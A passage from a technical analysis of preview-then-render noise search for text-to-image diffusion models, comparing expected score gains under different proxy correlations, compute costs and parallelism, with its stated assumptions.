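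The two-stage plan is also safer if the proxy is poor. With a correlation of zero, the five noises it keeps are no better than random ones, but choosing the best of five full renders still gains 1.16. A search with only one full render would gain nothing in that case, and it beats the two-stage plan only when the correlation is close to 0.9.

The exact split between full renders and previews isn't critical. At r = 0.4, four full renders and 80 previews give a gain of 1.76, and six full renders and 40 previews give 1.79. Kim and Lee found something similar for brightness and contrast. Whether they kept two, eight or 16 of the 64 previews, the distance to the target was 22 to 25 per cent smaller than with the same number of unscreened full renders.

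### How the answer changes with real costs

The time spent on decoding and scoring makes previews less attractive. Kim and Lee's SDXL timings suggest that decoding an image and encoding the prompt together take roughly as long as 2.5 denoising steps. Each preview then takes as long as 5.5 steps, and each full render as long as 62.5. In the time of eight full renders, the search can make only 79 previews and one full render, or 34 previews and five full renders. The break-even correlation rises from 0.54 to 0.59 for the single-render plan and from 0.15 to 0.18 for the two-stage plan. At r = 0.4, the two-stage plan gains 1.69 instead of 1.80.

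A faster teacher also reduces the benefit. With a 28-step teacher and four-step previews, as in Jia and colleagues' FLUX test, eight full renders take as much compute as five full renders and 21 previews. At r = 0.4, and not counting decoding or scoring, the two-stage search gains 1.59.

Weak proxies can be slightly useful if they are fast enough. On FLUX at 1024 pixels, Kim and Lee could make about 34 one-step previews in the time of one full render. The best correlation they measured for a learned score was about 0.12. At that correlation, replacing one of eight full renders with 34 previews would raise the expected gain from 1.42 to 1.51. On SDXL, only about 16 previews fit in the time of one full render and the correlation was about 0.02, so replacing one render with previews would lower the expected gain from 1.42 to 1.37.

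These calculations measure total computing time, which can differ from the user's waiting time when several processors work in parallel. Eight processors can make eight full renders in the time it takes to make one, which is 60 steps. The two-stage plan first needs eight rounds of three-step previews, so the user waits for 84 steps. A service that pays for every second of processor time might still prefer the two-stage search, while someone with idle processors might prefer the eight full renders.

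### What the example assumes

The example assumes that the noises are independent, that both scores are normally distributed, and that the correlation is known and equally strong for weak and strong candidates. If the proxy gives its highest scores to failed images, the previews may make the search worse. At a correlation of −0.1, the two-stage search would gain about 0.98, well below the 1.42 from eight full renders.

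The gains are averages, expressed in units of the spread of the scoring model's scores, so they don't measure how much people would like the images. A more efficient search may exploit the scoring model's mistakes more, because it reaches higher scores in the same time.

The two-stage plan also needs a direct test with learned scores, which neither Jia and colleagues nor Kim and Lee ran. This test can reuse the images rendered for the ranking test, so it needs no further rendering. For each prompt, one can take the best accurate score among the five noises with the highest proxy scores and compare it with the average best accurate score from eight random full renders.
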